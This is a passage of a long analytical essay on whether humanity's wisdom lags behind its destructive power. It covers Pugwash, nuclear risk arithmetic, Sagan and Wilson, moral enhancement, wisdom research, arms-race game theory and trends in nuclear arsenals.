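The Russell-Einstein Manifesto of 1955 asked scientists to hold a conference and governments to settle all their disputes peacefully. The conference took place in 1957 in the Canadian village of Pugwash, where twenty-two participants, including seven Americans, three Soviets and one Chinese, discussed radiation hazards, the control of nuclear weapons and the responsibilities of scientists. They set up a committee to continue the work, and the Pugwash conferences became a lasting channel between scientists of the Western and Soviet blocs.

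McMaster University's *Remember your humanity, and forget the rest*, an account based on Russell's archive, credits Pugwash with a "crucial role" in negotiating the 1963 treaty in which the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. It does not explain what Pugwash did that the negotiators could not have done without it, so it is safer to conclude only that the manifesto started the conferences, which may have helped with the treaty. Pugwash and one of its founders, Joseph Rotblat, shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize, though the prize is not evidence of how much difference they made.

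Governments did not renounce war. King complained in 1964 that they were still enlarging their arsenals despite the test ban, and that China had just tested its first bomb. The manifesto's clearest results were therefore modest measures of the kind von Neumann had recommended a month before it appeared.

### World government or ruin

Several of these warnings described only two possible outcomes. Russell and Einstein asked whether people would "put an end to the human race" or renounce war, and Baruch offered "World Peace or World Destruction". The physicist Leo Szilard wrote two years after the war that if the current trend continued for six months, events would more likely than not escape the control of both governments.

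As of 2026 there is no world government, and no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Szilard's six months passed without a settlement or a war, though "out of control" is vague enough that he could have claimed to be right. Decades of hostility between heavily armed states followed, with some partial agreements and some alarming near misses. The two-outcome forecasts had left out this possibility. Von Neumann avoided that mistake by refusing to predict whether war would come by 1980, but he thought energy might be free within a few decades, and it was not.

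Zaidi and Dafoe quote a listener's account of a speech from the late 1940s in which Russell argued that war between the superpowers was inevitable, so the United States should attack before the Soviet Union had a bomb. If the listener remembered correctly, Russell was recommending an attack that would probably have killed millions of people to prevent a war that has still not happened.

The absence of nuclear war so far does not show that the danger was small. If the chance of war had been 10 percent in every year since the first Soviet test, the chance of getting through all 77 years without one would have been about 1 in 3,300, so a risk that high is hard to believe. But the chance would have been 46 percent with a risk of 1 percent a year, and 93 percent with a risk of 0.1 percent. Survival so far is only about twice as likely at 0.1 percent as at 1 percent, and a steady risk of 1 percent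 a year would make war about 95 percent likely within three centuries.

The pessimists could therefore still be right in the long run if the risk never falls. But it could fall gradually, though Einstein seems to have assumed it had to fall all at once. If it started at 1 percent a year and halved every twenty years, humanity would have about a two-in-three chance of avoiding nuclear war forever without setting up a world government.

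## Immaturity or evolved limits: two explanations of the lag

Whether the risk of catastrophe will probably fall depends partly on why wisdom trails power. One explanation is that humanity is young and may grow up. Another is that evolution gave people instincts suited to small bands with simple tools, and that these instincts will keep producing bad decisions however long people live with modern technology. The astronomer Carl Sagan is the best-known source of the first explanation and the Harvard biologist Edward O. Wilson of the second, although each accepted part of the other's.

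### Technological adolescence

Sagan came to the subject through the search for radio signals from other worlds. In *The Quest for Extraterrestrial Intelligence* (1978), he guessed that the galaxy contains about a million civilizations capable of radio astronomy. The estimate depends heavily on how long such civilizations last, which was one of the things he knew least about. The number that exist at any one time equals the rate at which they appear multiplied by their average lifetime. If one appears every ten years and each destroys itself after a century, about ten exist at once. If each lasts ten million years, about a million do.

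A society slightly less advanced than humanity could not transmit at all, so the sender of a signal from space would probably be much more advanced than humanity. Sagan concluded that the sender must have lived through "technological adolescence", the image that Amodei later applied to AI, and that people would know survival was possible even before they decoded the signal.

A single message from another civilization would offer only limited comfort, because civilizations that had destroyed themselves would send nothing. The message would be compatible with a failure rate of 10 percent or of 99.9 percent. Sagan thought that if a thorough search found nothing, the most likely explanation would be that societies destroy themselves before they can broadcast. That conclusion seems premature, since intelligent life might be rare.

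In *Pale Blue Dot*, the source of Ord's quotation, Sagan (1994) argued that the deeper cause of technology's dangers is that "we have become powerful without becoming commensurately wise". He was explaining why he opposed a retreat to simpler technology. He thought only an authoritarian government could enforce one, that people would eventually rebel or cheat, and that a society without advanced technology would be helpless against an asteroid.

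Sagan also listed dates that fit the idea of an inexperienced species. Industry began using CFCs, the gases once common in refrigerators, around 1930. Scientists discovered in 1974 that CFCs attack the ozone layer, and about fifteen years later a worldwide ban on making them was taking effect. People took more than forty years to notice the danger but acted fairly quickly once they had. The response to nuclear weapons is less encouraging. Sagan dated the understanding of their global effects to 1983, but people knew in 1945 that one bomb could destroy a city, and governments then built tens of thousands more.

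Sagan was hopeful because people had often made lasting social changes that nearly everyone had thought impossible, but he feared that corruption, short-sighted leaders and quarrelling nations might prevent such a change this time. He wanted humans to settle other worlds so that a disaster on one would spare the rest. This would help even if nobody became wiser, but it would not protect against a war between the settlements. Sagan noted that people in space would have the advantage in any serious dispute with Earth.

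### Growing up without adults

Ord's comparison of humanity to a sixteen-year-old depends on the million-year lifespan he chose. He also mentions that *Homo erectus*, a close relative, lasted almost two million years, and with that lifespan humanity would be eight years old. If humanity lasted for the billion years or so that he expects the Earth to remain habitable, it would be less than a week old. Ord calls humanity an adolescent in one chapter and an infant in another, and Sagan's 1978 article also mentions both childhood and adolescence.

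The comparison illustrates that most of human history may lie ahead, but it also suggests that humanity's recklessness is a phase. All of this matters because of that second claim, which a ratio between two lengths of time can't show.

A sixteen-year-old's recklessness is usually a phase because human brains develop on a schedule that billions of people have already followed. Species have no such schedule, because natural selection adapts them to their surroundings rather than moving them toward a mature form. The million-year figure is a typical age at extinction, so it gives no reason to expect a species to become more sensible a fifth of the way through that span. If species did develop as individuals do, old age would follow adulthood, which is not what Sagan or Ord hopes for.

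Adolescents also have adults around them. An essay about Ord in *L'humanité peut-elle grandir* (2021) points out that teenagers can get advice from parents or older siblings. Parents can also take away the car keys and pay for damage. Sagan imagined that an older civilization might give humanity similar advice by sending "detailed prescriptions for the avoidance of technological disaster". But he estimated that the nearest civilization was about 300 light-years away, so a reply to any question would take about 600 years.

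The analogy is reassuring partly because nearly all sixteen-year-olds in rich countries reach adulthood, but nobody knows what proportion of technological civilizations survive to maturity. Ord cautions that humanity is not a typical species, since it has unusual power both to destroy and to protect itself. He told the Los Angeles Review of Books that he thinks of the precipice as a dangerous stretch of a journey rather than a cliff that people should back away from. That picture assumes the danger eventually ends, and the age of the species is no evidence that it will.

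A new driver may be a better comparison than an adolescent. New drivers of any age tend to crash more often than experienced ones, and they improve through practice. This suggests that the danger depends much more on how long people have had a particular technology than on how long humans have existed. The lag could then persist if a society gets a more powerful technology every few decades, because its members may always be beginners. The people who learn from a disaster also eventually die, which is why von Neumann worried about fading memories of 1945.

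### Stone Age emotions

Wilson's summary of the problem exists in several versions. On 9 September 2009 he appeared at Harvard with James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA. The Harvard Museum of Natural History announced the event as a conversation in *Looking Back, Looking Forward* (2009), though people who quote Wilson often call it a debate. Harvard Magazine's *James Watson and Edward O. Wilson* reports him saying that humanity's real problem was that "we have paleolithic emotions; medieval institutions; and god-like technology". Whitney's report for the student newspaper, *Scientists Recount Their Shared Pasts*, has "Middle Age institutions", so Wilson's exact words are uncertain.

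Three years later, in his book *The Social Conquest of Earth*, Wilson changed the wording, writing that humanity had created "a Star Wars civilization, with Stone Age emotions, medieval institutions, and god-like technology" (quoted in Milan, 2013, *Star Wars civilization*).

The two versions differ more in context than in wording. In the book, Wilson was describing a confused species that endangers itself and the rest of life. In 2009 he was asked whether people would solve the crises of the next hundred years, and his answer began, "Yes, if we are honest and smart." The famous line is therefore more fatalistic on its own than it was in the conversation. Wilson thought people needed to understand themselves, and Lundborg writes in *Wilson says selfish people, altruistic groups win* that he expected science to help with this more than religion or philosophy.

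Wilson's line conflates two kinds of lag. Emotions depend partly on genes, which change slowly, but a legislature can redesign an institution in a year if enough of its members want to. "Medieval" is also an exaggeration, since the International Atomic Energy Agency, for example, dates from 1957. The institutional lag could be the ordinary cultural lag Ogburn described, and only the emotional lag clearly needs an evolutionary explanation.

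The evolved-limits explanation is evolutionary mismatch, as in Russell's example of overeating dogs. By Sagan's count, people have lived in villages and cities for about 400 generations, and only three or four generations have lived with nuclear weapons. Even much more time might not help, because natural selection favours traits that help people leave more descendants, and a war that kills the cautious and the reckless alike gives the cautious no advantage.

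Sagan agreed with much of this. In *Who Speaks for Earth?*, the last episode of his 1980 television series *Cosmos*, he spoke of "dangerous evolutionary baggage" that included aggression, submission to leaders and hostility to outsiders. He also listed compassion, love for children and a desire to learn from history, and said it was uncertain which side of human nature would prevail. The better qualities presumably evolved too, so an instinct's evolutionary origin does not by itself show that it is unfit for modern life.

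### The argument for moral enhancement

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu developed the mismatch idea into a detailed argument in *Unfit for the Future* (2012). They worried about what they called Ultimate Harm, an event that would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

The argument starts from the premise that harming people is easier than benefiting them. Almost any driver could kill several pedestrians, but few will ever have the chance to save several lives. A body or a society works only when many parts are in order, so there are more ways to damage it than to improve it. As technology spreads, more people can do enormous damage. Suppose a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year. The chance that at least one does so that year is about 63 percent.

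Some critics doubt that doing harm is generally easier than doing good, since vaccination rid the world of smallpox, which had killed hundreds of millions of people. But eradication took many thousands of workers in dozens of countries, whereas a single laboratory might be able to release an engineered virus. The premise is also most plausible for the harms that matter most here, because nobody would be left to benefit after an extinction.

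Their second premise concerns moral psychology. Evolution favoured people who cared about their relatives, their friends and the near future, and who were wary of strangers. People also feel much more responsible for harm they do than for harm they allow, and less responsible when thousands of others contribute to the same harm. These attitudes worked tolerably well when hardly anyone could hurt people far away, but they work badly for climate change, where each driver adds a tiny amount to a harm that falls mostly on strangers and on people not yet born.

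The third premise is that liberal democracies inherit these limits, because their leaders need votes. Foreigners and future generations can't vote, so a politician who asks for large sacrifices on their behalf will probably lose to one who doesn't. Dictators have the same evolved psychology, so abolishing elections would be a poor solution.

Persson and Savulescu then argue that the usual remedies are too weak. In their reply to the British philosopher John Harris, they call traditional moral education "probably insufficient" to avert the danger. They also think that making people cleverer would create problems, since clever people can do more harm. They conclude that scientists should look for drugs or genetic methods that strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, and that people should use them.

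This conclusion also assumes that such methods can work. In 2005 Michael Kosfeld and colleagues reported that people who inhaled the hormone oxytocin trusted a stranger with more money in an investment game. But trust is different from altruism, and a more trusting public might be easier for a bad government to exploit. Later experiments by Carsten De Dreu and colleagues suggested that oxytocin can make people favour their own group, one of the tendencies Persson and Savulescu want to correct.

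### Freedom, history and the need for wise enhancers

Harris objected that moral enhancement threatens the freedom to do wrong, and that people deserve no credit for doing right if they could not have done otherwise. Persson and Savulescu answered that a person with a strong conscience is no less free than a person with a weak one. An honest shopkeeper could cheat her customers but doesn't want to, and a drug might simply make more people honest in the same way.

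This answer seems good if people choose the drug for themselves, but less convincing if governments force them to take it. Persson and Savulescu argued in a 2008 paper that safe moral enhancements should be obligatory, because the people who most need them are the least likely to want them. The freedom to commit mass murder may not be worth much, but compulsion would let somebody decide what counts as moral, and that person could easily be wrong.

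Harris also expected better reasoning to prevent much wrongdoing, since people often do wrong because they believe something false. False beliefs explain the actions of a racist who has been misled about other races, but not those of a terrorist who understands exactly what a virus will do.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell argued in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018) that moral concern has widened much further than the mismatch story would predict. Within about two centuries, reformers persuaded many societies to abolish slavery and recognise the rights of women and minorities. Human genes cannot have changed much in that time. Buchanan and Powell suggest that people evolved to be flexible, becoming hostile to outsiders when they see signs of hunger, disease or attack and more generous when they feel safe. If so, prosperity and good institutions could widen moral concern further without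 drugs, though a frightening enough crisis could narrow it again.

A defender of Persson and Savulescu can reply that people find it easier to stop mistreating their neighbours than to make sacrifices for people far away or in the distant future. Rich countries together still give well under 1 percent of their national income in foreign aid. People do sometimes make such sacrifices, as in Britain's expensive naval campaign against the Atlantic slave trade. On balance, the history refutes the strong claim that human nature prevents people from caring about strangers, but not the weaker claim that they care too little and too unreliably, given the weapons they now have. Persson and Savulescu may need only the weaker claim.

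The need for wise enhancers is a harder problem. Andersson (2014) states the objection in his title, *Moral Enhancement Won't Work For The Very Reason It Is Claimed To Be Desirable*. If people are too selfish and short-sighted to cut their emissions, they may also be too selfish and short-sighted to fund moral enhancement, take it and give it to the right people. Russell illustrated this bootstrapping problem with his love-philtre.

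As with Russell's physiologists, the problem is less severe if people already have a little of the quality they need. Voters who would never pay a tax voluntarily will sometimes vote for one that everyone must pay, and they might accept enhancement on the same terms. Countries would find it harder to agree than citizens do, because a government might fear that gentler citizens would make worse soldiers and refuse to go first.

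Partial success could also leave much of the danger in place. In the example of the million people, halving each person's chance of causing a catastrophe would reduce the yearly risk only from 63 to 39 percent. *Moral bioenhancement and agential risks* adds that enhancement could make some malicious people more dangerous and others less so. A greedy blackmailer might give up his plans if he felt more compassion, but a fanatic who believed that killing everyone would end their suffering might become more determined.

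### Whether the gap can close

If wisdom lags behind technology mainly because people are inexperienced, one would expect governments to get faster at recognising and handling new dangers. The gap could close as long as people learned faster than new dangers arrived, and the most urgent task in the meantime would be to avoid irreversible mistakes. If evolved limits are the main cause, one would expect people to keep making the same mistakes even when they know better, especially when the victims are distant or unborn, and more time alone would do little to close the gap.

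Even so, people might close the gap without changing human nature. Judges, like everyone else, tend to favour their relatives, and long experience may not cure them of it. Legal systems deal with this by forbidding judges to hear their relatives' cases, which makes the courts fairer without making the judges less partial. Evolved limits are therefore as good an argument for better institutions as for drugs. Governments could start on the institutions now, whereas a programme of genetic selection would take decades to produce its first adults, and longer before any of them led a government.

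A rule about judges works, however, because a higher court can overturn the verdict of a judge who ignores it. Nuclear powers find it much harder to agree on anyone who could overrule them, as the failure of the Baruch Plan showed.

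## What civilizational wisdom means and whether it can be measured

If rules can make a court fairer than its judges, a civilization's wisdom cannot simply be the average wisdom of its people. But "wisdom" originally described individuals, and philosophers and psychologists have worked out its meaning in much more detail for a person than for a society.

### Wisdom in one person

In Plato's *Apology*, an oracle declares that nobody is wiser than Socrates. Puzzled, Socrates questions politicians, poets and craftsmen, and finds that they claim to know things they don't, whereas he makes no such claim. Philosophers call this awareness of the limits of one's knowledge epistemic humility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026) points out that many people who believe they are not wise are right, so wisdom must require more than epistemic humility.

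Most philosophers think a wise person knows how to live well. Stephen Grimm divides this into knowing what is good for people, how far one is from having it, and a strategy for getting it. A civilization might have the first without the second if its people wanted to survive but didn't know how close they were to disaster. Jason Swartwood compares practical wisdom to the expertise of firefighters, who make reliably good decisions partly by intuition. But firefighters become experts by attending many fires and seeing what happens. People rarely get such clear feedback on moral decisions, and they could never get it on how to avoid extinction.

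Philosophers disagree about whether a wise person has to act on their knowledge of how to live well. Dennis Whitcomb thinks that a deeply depressed man who has this knowledge, but no desire to use it, is still wise, and that even an evil person could be wise. Aristotle held that nobody can have practical wisdom without being good. The stricter view makes more sense for a civilization, because a government that understands a danger but does nothing about it is no safer than one that doesn't understand it.

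Psychologists began studying wisdom seriously around 1980. In the Berlin wisdom paradigm, which Paul Baltes and colleagues developed, participants think aloud about an invented person's problem, such as that of a fifteen-year-old girl who wants to leave home immediately. Trained raters then score the transcript on five criteria: factual knowledge about life, knowledge of how to deal with its problems, attention to the person's age and circumstances, acceptance that people's values differ, and recognition of uncertainty. A participant who answers that no girl of that age should leave home would score badly, and would do better by first asking whether she is in danger there.

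Glück, König and colleagues (2013), in *How to measure wisdom*, gave a Berlin problem to 47 Austrians whom others had nominated as wise and compared their answers with those of 47 people of similar age and sex. Two students rated each answer from 1 to 7 on each criterion. Their ratings correlated at 0.47 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement, so they often disagreed about a particular answer. The total of all ten ratings was more dependable, with an internal consistency of 0.85, because one rater's quirks affect a total less.

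A reliable score can still measure something other than wisdom. The nominees averaged 3.17 and the comparison group 2.62, but the difference was only marginally significant after Glück and colleagues controlled for the nominees' better education and vocabulary. Scores on the Berlin problem also correlated at only 0.23 to 0.30 with three self-report questionnaires. At 0.30, one score accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in the other, so someone who seems very wise on one test may seem ordinary on another.

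Another problem with questionnaires is that wise people, who know their own limits, may rate themselves lower than fools do. One remedy is to ask people how they handled a particular recent conflict. In *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, a study of 4,463 people, such answers seemed free of self-deception.

In July 2019, wisdom researchers met in Toronto to settle some of their disagreements. *The Science of Wisdom in a Polarized World* (Grossmann, Weststrate and Ardelt, 2020) presents the resulting "common wisdom model", which treats wisdom as morally grounded metacognition (thinking about one's own thinking). The commentary *The Missing Links* (2020) lists epistemic humility, balancing different viewpoints and adapting to the context among the parts of this metacognition. "Morally grounded" means, roughly, that people use these skills for more than their own advantage.

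*Thirty Years of Psychological Wisdom Research* (Dong, Weststrate and Fournier, 2023) combined the results of many studies and found that people with high wisdom scores tend to be more open to new experiences and to have greater well-being. *Looking Beyond Linear* (Glück, Weststrate and Scherpf, 2022) reports that the link with well-being is mostly moderate for questionnaires but weak, absent or even negative for open-ended problems like the Berlin ones. *Navigating the Unknown* (Grossmann and Weststrate) also connects wise reasoning with cooperation and reduced polarization, which matter more for a civilization. But researchers often measured everything at a single time, as *Wisdom in time* points out, so they can't tell whether wisdom causes these benefits. These findings also don't show that a high scorer would handle a nuclear crisis well.

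### Why individual wisdom does not add up

A society's average score on even a perfect wisdom test would be a poor guide to how wisely it behaves. In a 2026 symposium, the psychologists Sternberg, Glück and Ferrari discussed whether groups can be wise. Sternberg listed several ways in which groups become foolish, drawn largely from research on groupthink. Members keep their doubts to themselves, some police the others' opinions, and everyone takes silence for agreement. Ten ministers could all do very well on the Berlin problems and still vote unanimously for a war that each privately thought was a mistake, because each believed the other nine were in favour.

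Ordinary people can also act wisely together if they have good rules. Ferrari gives the example of pilots and air traffic controllers, who confirm each other's instructions. If a pilot mishears one instruction in 100, and reading instructions back catches nine out of ten of these errors, only one error in 1,000 instructions gets through, even though neither person has become wiser. Glück thinks democratic constitutions work similarly, by pushing leaders to consider other people's views and the good of the whole population, whether or not they are inclined to.

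Glück also cites James Surowiecki's argument that a group can make wiser decisions than its wisest member if its members know different things and nobody dominates. Sternberg is much more sceptical of crowds. He points out that voters have enthusiastically elected dictators, and that the people of Salem persecuted their neighbours for witchcraft. Both can be right, depending on how accurate and independent the voters are. If five advisers each have a 70 percent chance of being right, independently of each other, the majority will be right about 84 percent of the time. If all five rely on the same mistaken briefing, consulting five is no better than consulting one. And if each has only a 40 percent chance of being right, again independently, the majority will be right about 32 percent of the time, which is worse than relying on a single adviser.

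An arms race can end badly even when everyone understands the situation and reasons well. Suppose countries A and B each decide whether to build a new weapon, and each rates the possible outcomes from 0 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | B refrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A refrains | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A builds | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

A's leaders see that if B refrains, they get 4 by building and 3 by refraining. If B builds, they get 1 by building and 0 by refraining. So they build regardless of what B does. B's leaders reason the same way, and both countries end up with 1 when they could have had 3 by both refraining. Better forecasting would not help, since it would only make each side more certain that the other would build.

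Someone might object that these leaders are clever rather than wise, because they care only about their own country. If A's leaders cared about B's citizens as much as their own, they would compare the two countries' combined payoffs. Refraining gives a total of 6 instead of 4 if B refrains, and 4 instead of 2 if B builds, so they would refrain. Moral wisdom on both sides would solve the problem. But if only A's leaders had it, B would build and A's citizens would get 0, and they might reasonably want different leaders.

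Rules can solve the problem even if leaders remain selfish. If inspectors always caught a country that built the weapon, and it lost 2 points as a penalty, it would score 2 by building and 3 by refraining when the other side refrained, and −1 by building and 0 by refraining when the other side built. Selfish leaders would therefore refrain in either case.

Repetition can help as well. Suppose each side promises to refrain for as long as the other does. A country that builds then gains 1 point immediately but loses 2 points in every later round, so it does at least as well by keeping the promise as long as there is always at least a one-in-three chance of another round. This doesn't work for a weapon that would let the first country to build it win outright, because the winner would face no later rounds.

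### Ord's civilizational virtues

Ord sometimes treats humanity as though it were a single person and asks what character it has. He calls its good traits civilizational virtues. Prudence would mean not gambling a very long future for small or brief gains. Patience would mean putting off irreversible choices until people understood them. In his Los Angeles Review of Books interview with Fitch, Ord said that a more mature humanity would put as much time and talent into governing new technologies as it now puts into developing them. He also said that once humanity was safe, it could spend centuries discussing what to do with its future.

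This is useful as a standard because it lets people ask whether a policy would make sense to someone who expected to live through all of its consequences, which governments seldom ask. It can mislead as an explanation, because humanity as a whole does not make decisions. In the arms race above, an observer might call the two countries together reckless, but each built the weapon out of something very like prudence, so telling either of them to be more prudent would not help.

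Ord seems to accept this, since he said that humanity can gain "wisdom and prudence and patience" only through new institutions. One of his suggestions was to reserve seats in the US Senate or the House of Lords for representatives of future generations. This might correct a moral lag, in which voters neglect people who are not yet born, but it would do little about coordination between countries, because US senators representing future generations would still have to worry about what China was building.

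The virtues can also conflict. Patience is dangerous when a risk already exists and accumulates every year, as with nuclear weapons on high alert. Too much prudence can also do harm. Ord warned that institutions determined never to fail even once might overreach and reduce humanity's potential without anyone noticing.

### What could be counted

Foresight is the easiest part of civilizational wisdom to score. A common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the probability a forecaster gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it an 80 percent chance scores 0.04, and one who gave it 40 percent scores 0.36. Over hundreds of questions, these scores separate good forecasters from bad ones fairly well.

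Scoring forecasts works badly for rare catastrophes. Ord told Fitch that pinning down a 1 percent chance might take a thousand trials. Suppose one expert puts the chance of nuclear war at 1 percent a year and another puts it at 0.1 percent. After ten years of peace, their average Brier scores are 0.0001 and 0.000001. Both scores are close to zero, which is perfect, even though the experts' estimates differ tenfold. Governments can also commission excellent forecasts and ignore them.

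The speed of response to known hazards captures more, because people have to notice a danger, agree about it and then act. But a fast response can be the wrong one, and hazards differ in difficulty. Banning ozone-damaging CFCs, which a fairly small number of companies made and could replace, was easier than giving up fossil fuels, which nearly everyone uses. If responses slow over the decades, it may be because governments have already dealt with the easy problems.

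Spending on prevention indicates what people care about when they have to pay for it. A review of *The Precipice* in The New York Review of Books repeats Ord's estimate that the world spends less than a thousandth of one percent of its income on preventing technological self-destruction, which is less than a hundredth of what it spends on ice cream. With world income at roughly $85 trillion when Ord wrote, that is less than $850 million a year. But this figure measures effort rather than results. Funding for a laboratory that collects dangerous viruses to prepare for pandemics would count as prevention, even though a leak from the laboratory could start one. And a civilization that had never built nuclear weapons would not need to spend money guarding them.

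Treaty compliance is a better measure of restraint and coordination because it shows whether countries keep promises that limit their power. But a perfect record may just mean that the treaty required nothing difficult, or it may be false. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme to make them, so for years the treaty looked more successful than it was.

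Near misses, such as false alarms of a missile attack, happen much more often than disasters, so there are more of them to count, but the count depends on how many people report. Suppose a country has ten near misses in a year and its officers report 20 percent of them. It then improves its procedures and encourages honesty, and the next year it has only five near misses, of which officers report 80 percent. The official count rises from two to four even though the real number fell by half. Even an accurate count is hard to interpret, because nobody knows what fraction of near misses would have become wars.

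### Three hard cases

Nuclear deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a devastating response. Its defenders can say that it has made leaders careful and helped prevent a major war between the nuclear powers. Its critics say that governments have staked hundreds of millions of lives on never making a serious mistake.

Both could be right, because they may be judging different decision-makers. Once the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs, the United States may have been wise to keep its own, even if the two countries together were behaving foolishly. The verdict also depends on how long the policy is meant to last. Even a small yearly risk of nuclear war adds up over centuries, so deterrence could be sensible as a stopgap but terrible as a permanent policy.

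Refusing a promising technology is hard to judge for a different reason. A vaccine that spread from person to person like a cold could protect poor countries very cheaply, but it might mutate into something dangerous. If a society refuses to release it, nobody will find out whether the refusal prevented a pandemic or let millions die of a disease the vaccine could have prevented. One society might refuse after years of careful research and set a date for reconsidering, while another might refuse because a popular television presenter disliked the idea. Only the first would have shown much wisdom, even though the results would be the same.

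Luck creates a similar problem. During the Cuban Missile Crisis, whether war broke out may have depended partly on the aim of the Cuban gunners. If wisdom is measured by whether peace holds, leaders who made the same decisions could be rated wiser if the gunners missed than if they hit.

In *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, Glück and Weststrate (2022) judge whether behaviour is wise by its features, such as whether people listened to all sides and examined their own biases, rather than by its outcome. They point out that aggressive behaviour is still aggressive even if it harms nobody. Good decisions should make good outcomes more likely, but some situations have no good resolution.

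We can learn little from a civilization's survival about how wise it was or how much danger it faced. Even a reckless civilization with a 20 percent chance of destroying itself in a century would probably survive that century.

### The charge that wisdom explains nothing

A sceptic might say that the wisdom gap argument is circular. Its supporters say that humanity is in danger because it lacks wisdom, but their evidence that it lacks wisdom is the danger itself. If "wisdom" just means whatever keeps a civilization safe, then "civilizations perish for lack of wisdom" explains as little as the claim, made by a would-be doctor in a Molière play, that opium puts people to sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

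Measuring wisdom by how much power a society can safely handle would badly damage the argument. The third step, that a civilization's safety depends on its wisdom relative to its power, would become true by definition. The second step, that wisdom grows more slowly than power, would merely restate the conclusion that danger is rising. No history could count against the theory either, since its defenders could attribute extinction to a lack of wisdom and survival to sufficient wisdom or luck.

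Some wisdom researchers reason this way. Sternberg, Conway and Halpern (2022), in *How Intelligence Can Be a Solution to Consequential World Problems*, observed that average IQ rose by about 30 points during the twentieth century, while wars, pollution and dictatorships continued. This is decent evidence that higher IQ scores are not enough to solve such problems. In the 2026 symposium, Sternberg and colleagues went further, inferring from the world's unsolved problems that its leaders lack wisdom. But these problems could persist even under wise leaders, if those leaders were badly outnumbered or stuck in something like the arms race described above.

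The charge of vagueness also has a political side. Sternberg cites the "No Kings" demonstrations against the American government as an example of crowds acting for good. A supporter of that government might conclude that Sternberg calls people wise when they agree with him. Glück replies that even intolerant people imagine wise individuals as more tolerant than themselves, which suggests that the idea is not purely partisan. Wisdom tests also differ in how closely they track people's values. *Wisdom and value orientations* found that two questionnaires were each related to five or six kinds of value, but that none of the open-ended tests was related to more than one.

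The best reply to the sceptic is to define civilizational wisdom by capacities that people can observe before they know how things will turn out. One could ask whether a government scores its own forecasts, whether its leaders can reach a rival's leaders within an hour, whether junior officials can report a danger without losing their jobs, and whether anyone has the authority to stop a hazardous experiment. Assessors could grade countries on these capacities without knowing their accident records. Researchers could then check whether high-scoring countries have fewer chemical explosions, laboratory leaks and epidemic deaths than low-scoring countries that face similar hazards. If they don't, that would be evidence against step 3.

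This makes the claim testable and no longer circular, but capacities that prevent chemical explosions may not prevent extinction, since engineers can learn from past explosions and no one would be left to learn from extinction. People will also disagree about what belongs on the list. Swartwood argues that wisdom is an ideal of how people ought to live, so research alone can't settle what it includes. They can still agree, though, on whether a country has a working hotline.

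Combining the capacities into a single score is harder still. Suppose one country scores 9 out of 10 for foresight and 3 for coordination, while another scores 5 and 6. The first has the higher average, 6 against 5.5. But if disasters result from a country's weakest capacity, as one nearly did when Khrushchev lost control of his own commanders, the second country is safer. It may be better to assess separately whether each capacity has kept up with the power it is supposed to control.

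## Evidence that catastrophic risk has outgrown the means of managing it

Testing whether control has kept up with power means comparing how much harm people have been able to do since 1945 with the treaties, staff, money and plans they rely on to prevent it. For nuclear weapons, both are fairly well documented, and the records do not show a gap that has widened steadily since Hiroshima. The records for biology are patchier, but the trend looks worse.

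### Destructive power since 1945

The bomb dropped on Hiroshima in 1945 released as much energy as about 15,000 tons of TNT. In 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb equivalent to about 50 million tons, more than 3,000 times as powerful. Nobody has tested a bigger one since, and most warheads in service today are equivalent to a few hundred thousand tons or less.

The yield of the biggest bomb is a poor guide to the destructive power of nuclear arsenals after the early 1960s. Once missiles became accurate enough, military planners preferred several smaller warheads to one huge one, because the area a blast flattens grows more slowly than its energy. Ten explosions equal to 100,000 tons of TNT each flatten about twice as much ground as one equal to a million tons.

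The number of warheads is a better guide, and it has fallen 83 percent from its peak. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025), in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a regularly updated estimate from the Federation of American Scientists, put the total at about 70,300 at the 1986 peak and 12,187 at the start of 2026. Most of the reduction came in the 1990s. They warn against comparing today's total with similar ones from the 1950s, because modern forces are far more capable.

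The total also includes retired warheads that Russia and the United States have yet to dismantle. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, estimate that 9,745 warheads were available for use in January 2026, about 130 more than a year earlier. That was the ninth yearly rise in a row, according to the Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). The total is still falling only because the two countries are dismantling old warheads, and Kristensen and Korda expect that new ones may soon be added faster than old ones are dismantled. Between 2,100 and 2,200 warheads are on high alert.

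One country had nuclear weapons in 1945, five had them by 1964, and nine have them now. Five nuclear states make ten pairs that could fight each other, and nine make thirty-six. Most of those pairs have no serious quarrel, but India and Pakistan do, and so do North Korea and the United States.

Biological power is harder to count because it consists mainly of what people know how to make. The price of ordering a gene has fallen from several dollars per letter of DNA around 2000 to less than ten cents today. Virologists built a working poliovirus from ordered DNA in 2002. By 2017 another team had built horsepox, a much larger virus related to smallpox, for about $100,000.

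Causing a pandemic has become easier, but by less than the fall in the price of DNA suggests, because the necessary skills have not become easier to acquire at the same rate. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had plenty of money and several trained scientists, but when it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo in 1993 it used a harmless vaccine strain and hurt nobody. Still, more people are clearly gaining more of this ability, and governments cannot dismantle it as they could a nuclear arsenal.

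Annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and industry have also grown, from about 6 billion tonnes in 1950 to roughly 38 billion now. Emissions are an odd measure of power because the warming they cause is unintended, but they show how much people can now alter the planet by accident.

### The means of management

The New START treaty allowed Russia and the United States to deploy up to 1,550 long-range warheads each, on up to 700 missiles and bombers, and provided for inspections and regular exchanges of data. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, although American officials judged that it stayed close to the limits. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, and as the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* points out, that left the two countries' long-range arsenals without a treaty limit for the first time since 1972.

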